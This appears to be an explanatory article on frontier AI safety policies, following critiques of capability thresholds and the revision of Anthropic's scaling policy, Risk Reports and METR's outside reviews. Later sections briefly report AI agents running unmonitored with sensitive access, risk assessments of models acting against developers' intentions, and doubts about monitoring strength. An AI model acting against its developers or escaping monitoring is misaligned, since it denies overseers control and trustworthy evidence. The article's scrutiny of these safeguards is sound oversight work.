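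Nvidia's document fits the term better. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Nvidia also calls it a "risk management framework" in the text, so the unusual title matters little. But it has no capability threshold. The Forum treats such thresholds as central, and the Seoul text would allow a company to replace them only with another kind of threshold.

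Samsung's document has "AI Safety Framework" in its title, as G42's does, but METR treats it as a similar document outside the main group. This may be because the Seoul definition of frontier AI covers only general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models, and AI small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to qualify. IBM also signed the pledge, but it falls short because its summary of existing practices is not a framework for managing severe risks.

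The legal names cannot settle these cases, because whether they apply depends on the company as well as the document. A large developer that published a thin document in California would still have a frontier AI framework, though perhaps an inadequate one. A small laboratory could write a better document and have no legal duty to publish it. "Frontier safety policy" is more useful for comparing the two, as long as people remember that a document has to meet few requirements to be called one.

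### When governments write the framework

Another drawback of "framework" is that governments use it for their own rules. In October 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presented six principles for legislation and executive action from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. A US proposal from the following month with no named author, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), has almost the same name as the document the EU code requires.

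Unlike a company policy, it would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires, much as the US government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Federal examiners would work inside the companies with full access to their models, and defence contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability. The main objection behind the proposal is that companies currently decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, uses nearly the same phrase for the companies' own documents, calling them "Frontier AI Safety and Security Frameworks".

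## Criticisms of the genre and the replies

Many objections to frontier safety policies date from 2023, when the first policies had just appeared. Companies have since had three years to put theirs into practice, so there is now evidence on some points that early critics and defenders could only guess at.

### Capability thresholds without risk thresholds

A capability threshold specifies what a model can do, but not how likely a catastrophe becomes once a model can do it, or how much of that risk the company would accept. This omission was central to Simeon Campos's criticism in 2023. He described risk management as showing that risks are below an acceptable level, so an organisation must first state that level, for instance a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. He cited a similar rule from American nuclear regulators, under which a reactor design's calculated frequency of core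 damage must not exceed once in 10,000 years.

He then compared METR's components of a good RSP with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for managing risk.

| METR's component | Counterpart in ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing from RSPs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Criteria for how much risk, and of what type, the organisation will take | A stated likelihood of harm, and so any argument that a model which passes the tests is safe |
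| Protections and evaluation | Analysis of causes, likelihood and consequences, compared with the criteria | A systematic search for risks, including those from several capabilities in combination |
| Response | Treatment, by avoiding, reducing, sharing or knowingly keeping the risk | A target that shows when the safeguards have reduced the risk enough |
| Accountability | Monitoring, recording and reporting | Little, except reports to the people at risk before a model's release |

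Campos wrote that risk managers in fields such as medical devices consider ISO 31000 extremely weak, and that RSPs fell short even of that standard. One of his examples was a threshold for models that would let most people with a life sciences degree create a bioweapon. Without a figure for acceptable risk, nobody could say whether a model that let only a tenth of them do so would be acceptable.

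Campos's own organisation, SaferAI, has argued this case ever since, most thoroughly in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Campos and five co-authors scored twelve companies' documents on 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. They adapted the criteria from an earlier scheme by Campos and others, which drew on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

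Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. For loss of control, companies typically described open research questions instead of safeguards. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

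The percentages measure distance from SaferAI's ideal, and the scoring involved subjective judgment. The criteria also cover only whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it.

The usual reply is that the science cannot yet support reliable probabilities. Anthropic gave a version of this reply in 2024, when it removed a fixed safety margin between its current models and a capability threshold. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the margin should be. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, gives a more telling example. In May 2025 the company switched on stricter safeguards against biological weapons because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised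 trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a company cannot tell whether the risk is high or low for one of the threats it has studied most, a probability such as 0.1% would be largely guesswork.

SaferAI's scores support this reply only in part. A company that copied the best practice of its peers would score 39% on risk analysis, the lowest such score of the four areas, but 75% on governance, where the median score is 20%. The evaluation suggests that companies can borrow governance from older industries, while risk analysis may need methods that are still under development. Immature science does not explain why a company has no internal audit, or prevent it from stating how much risk it would accept, since that is a choice rather than a measurement. Campos pointed out that the nuclear industry once lacked data too, and learned to estimate the odds of rare accidents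 by practising.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

The company that writes a frontier safety policy also judges whether a model has crossed its thresholds, and it can revise the policy before acting on that judgment. Anthropic's changelog contains a small example from May 2025, the month the company brought its ASL-3 safeguards into force. Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, explaining that the threats in question did not warrant it.

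Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a much bigger change. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

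Anthropic now relies largely on two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

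An appendix on competitors preserves part of the old promise to delay:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors have strong safety measures.** It will delay until its own are at least as good.
- **One competitor has a markedly better safeguard.** It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard if the cost is comparable, but will not necessarily delay.

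None of these covers a close race against careless competitors, which is the case that motivated the rewrite.

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it by pointing to the original aims of the policies. He says that in 2023 they were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulation could later require, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. In his view the policy worked when it set an ambitious but achievable target, as it did for Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. The higher levels seemed to require security against state-backed attackers, which he thought the company could not achieve in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. Because crossing a threshold would have had such serious consequences, staff were under pressure to conclude that models had not crossed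 it, though he does not think their judgments were unreasonable.

This is a serious argument for dropping a promise that nobody expected to keep. Accepting it also means accepting much of the critics' case, because it implies that the company's judgment was under pressure when the promise was about to become burdensome.

Oliver Habryka responded that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He therefore considers the change a broken promise, even though the text had always allowed revisions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The dispute resurfaced in October, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed version 3.0 among nine complaints about the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

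Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy roughly satisfies METR's 2023 definition of an RSP, because it names dangerous capabilities and describes what safety would require at each. Of the five components METR wanted, it strengthens accountability by requiring outside review when a report on the most capable models is heavily redacted. But it largely lacks the response component, because Anthropic promises to delay only in the circumstances listed in the appendix.

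METR's 2023 escape clause let a company openly continue unsafe scaling only after it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy turns what METR treated as an emergency exception into the normal rule. It keeps a milder requirement to be open, under which Anthropic will acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

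Ryan Greenblatt, who defended RSPs in 2023, has also lowered his expectations. In a later note on *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, he wished he had said that AI companies probably won't pause unilaterally, and that the policies can therefore help mainly by building consensus or motivating work on countermeasures. He thought companies could still promise to let an outside body examine all the relevant evidence and publish its view of the risk. But he had become somewhat more interested in work other than commitments, such as gathering evidence of danger that might convince others. Karnofsky likewise does not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's brief and partial halt in August 2026 is only weak evidence against their views.

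### What a policy shows about the actual risk

Even a strict policy that never changed would only state what a company intends to do. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to maintain safeguards that include its classifiers, the filters that block help with biological weapons. In August 2026 the company disclosed that these filters had been off for eleven months on some 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its previous risk assessment for the worse, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

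The same disclosure is also the best evidence for the defence, because it appeared in a Risk Report that the policy requires, and publishing such failures gives outsiders something to check. The report disclosed other failures too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among them an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, and training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

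METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

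The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. These terms have since changed. According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), the company announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and it has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

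The next test concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had revised its threshold for this since February. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) sets out the two ways to meet the current version. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or the company sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improve at twice the baseline pace, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

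Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Although the threshold included a number, the figures were so close to it that the result depended on judgment.

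METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions made it hard for readers to form their own view.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, and that waiting for benchmark results could delay a safety decision until after the research it was supposed to govern. But Anthropic does not identify the future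 models in the filing, or state how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

Meeting the threshold did not trigger a halt. The policy calls for Anthropic to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also calls for ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than its bug bounty participants do. Risk Reports, which are subject to external review, must cover all this. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further.

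In 2023 METR suggested that an RSP might commit a company to pause indefinitely if AI could automate AI research and so quickly bring on extreme dangers. Anthropic's threshold comes before full automation, so the two cases differ. Still, the company has now reached one of the most serious thresholds in its policy, and the required response is more monitoring, research and reporting.

### Borrowed credit and weaker laws

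In the 2023 dialogue, Habryka accused defenders of RSPs of a motte-and-bailey, retreating to an easily defended claim while benefiting from one that is harder to defend. He agreed that the ideal RSP METR described could be great, but the only one that existed was Anthropic's, which he thought had no force.

He called Anthropic's policy an IOU because it postponed its most important decisions, the tests and safeguards for AI Safety Level 4. He feared that people would stop pressing the company because it had promised to make those decisions later. By then, too many AI safety researchers might depend on good relations with AI companies to object. Greenblatt thought there was about a 60% chance that Anthropic would fill in the missing parts within two years if no model reached level 3 first, and Habryka roughly agreed.

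According to its changelog, Anthropic added higher thresholds to its policy in March 2025, along with more detail on the safeguards for some of them. In the same revision, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Version 3.0 then replaced specific lists of controls for future levels, which Anthropic had come to consider too rigid, with a description of the safety argument a developer should be able to make.

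Campos was more worried about legislators. He thought a defender could answer any criticism of a weak policy by pointing out that the general scheme allowed for a stronger one. He expected companies to promote weak policies by arguing that pausing was unrealistic and bad for innovation. Legislators would struggle to tell weak policies from strong ones, because the differences were in technical details without numbers, and they would like a proposal that seemed to involve no trade-off between progress and safety.

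After the Seoul summit in 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued that these policies no longer deserved most of the movement's political energy. It called them useful as one layer of defence, but argued that companies could break their promises without serious consequences and that the pursuit of profit would weaken those promises. The newsletter called for binding law, and proposed obligations on chip designers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers as a promising place to start.

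METR, which called RSPs only a first step, revised its post in October 2023 after readers worried that people would see RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate worldwide pause if one were achievable. A reader of the newsletter made a fuller case for voluntary promises, arguing that breaking one makes a company look untrustworthy and can expose it to claims of deceptive advertising or of misleading shareholders. The reader added that the teams and procedures set up to keep a promise are hard to dismantle, and that in many industries safety practices first enter law through self-governance. The shareholder argument looks stronger now that Anthropic has announced a threshold decision in a prospectus.

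The later laws bear out the prediction that the policies would lead to regulation. Both the EU code and California's SB 53 are built around the companies' own documents, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small for Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

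The content of the laws is closer to what Campos feared. Karnofsky acknowledges that lawmakers have not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. He attributes this to a decline in political support for strict regulation since 2023, when that support was near its peak. That decline could explain the laws' content even if the policies had no effect on it, and nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the policies.

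Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, but a draft federal bill that the company shared with Congress in 2026 would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz was not convinced that the bill was better than passing nothing. METR expected in 2023 that outsiders would probably seek higher standards than developers had set for themselves, but in California the main standard that a large developer must meet is still the one it wrote.
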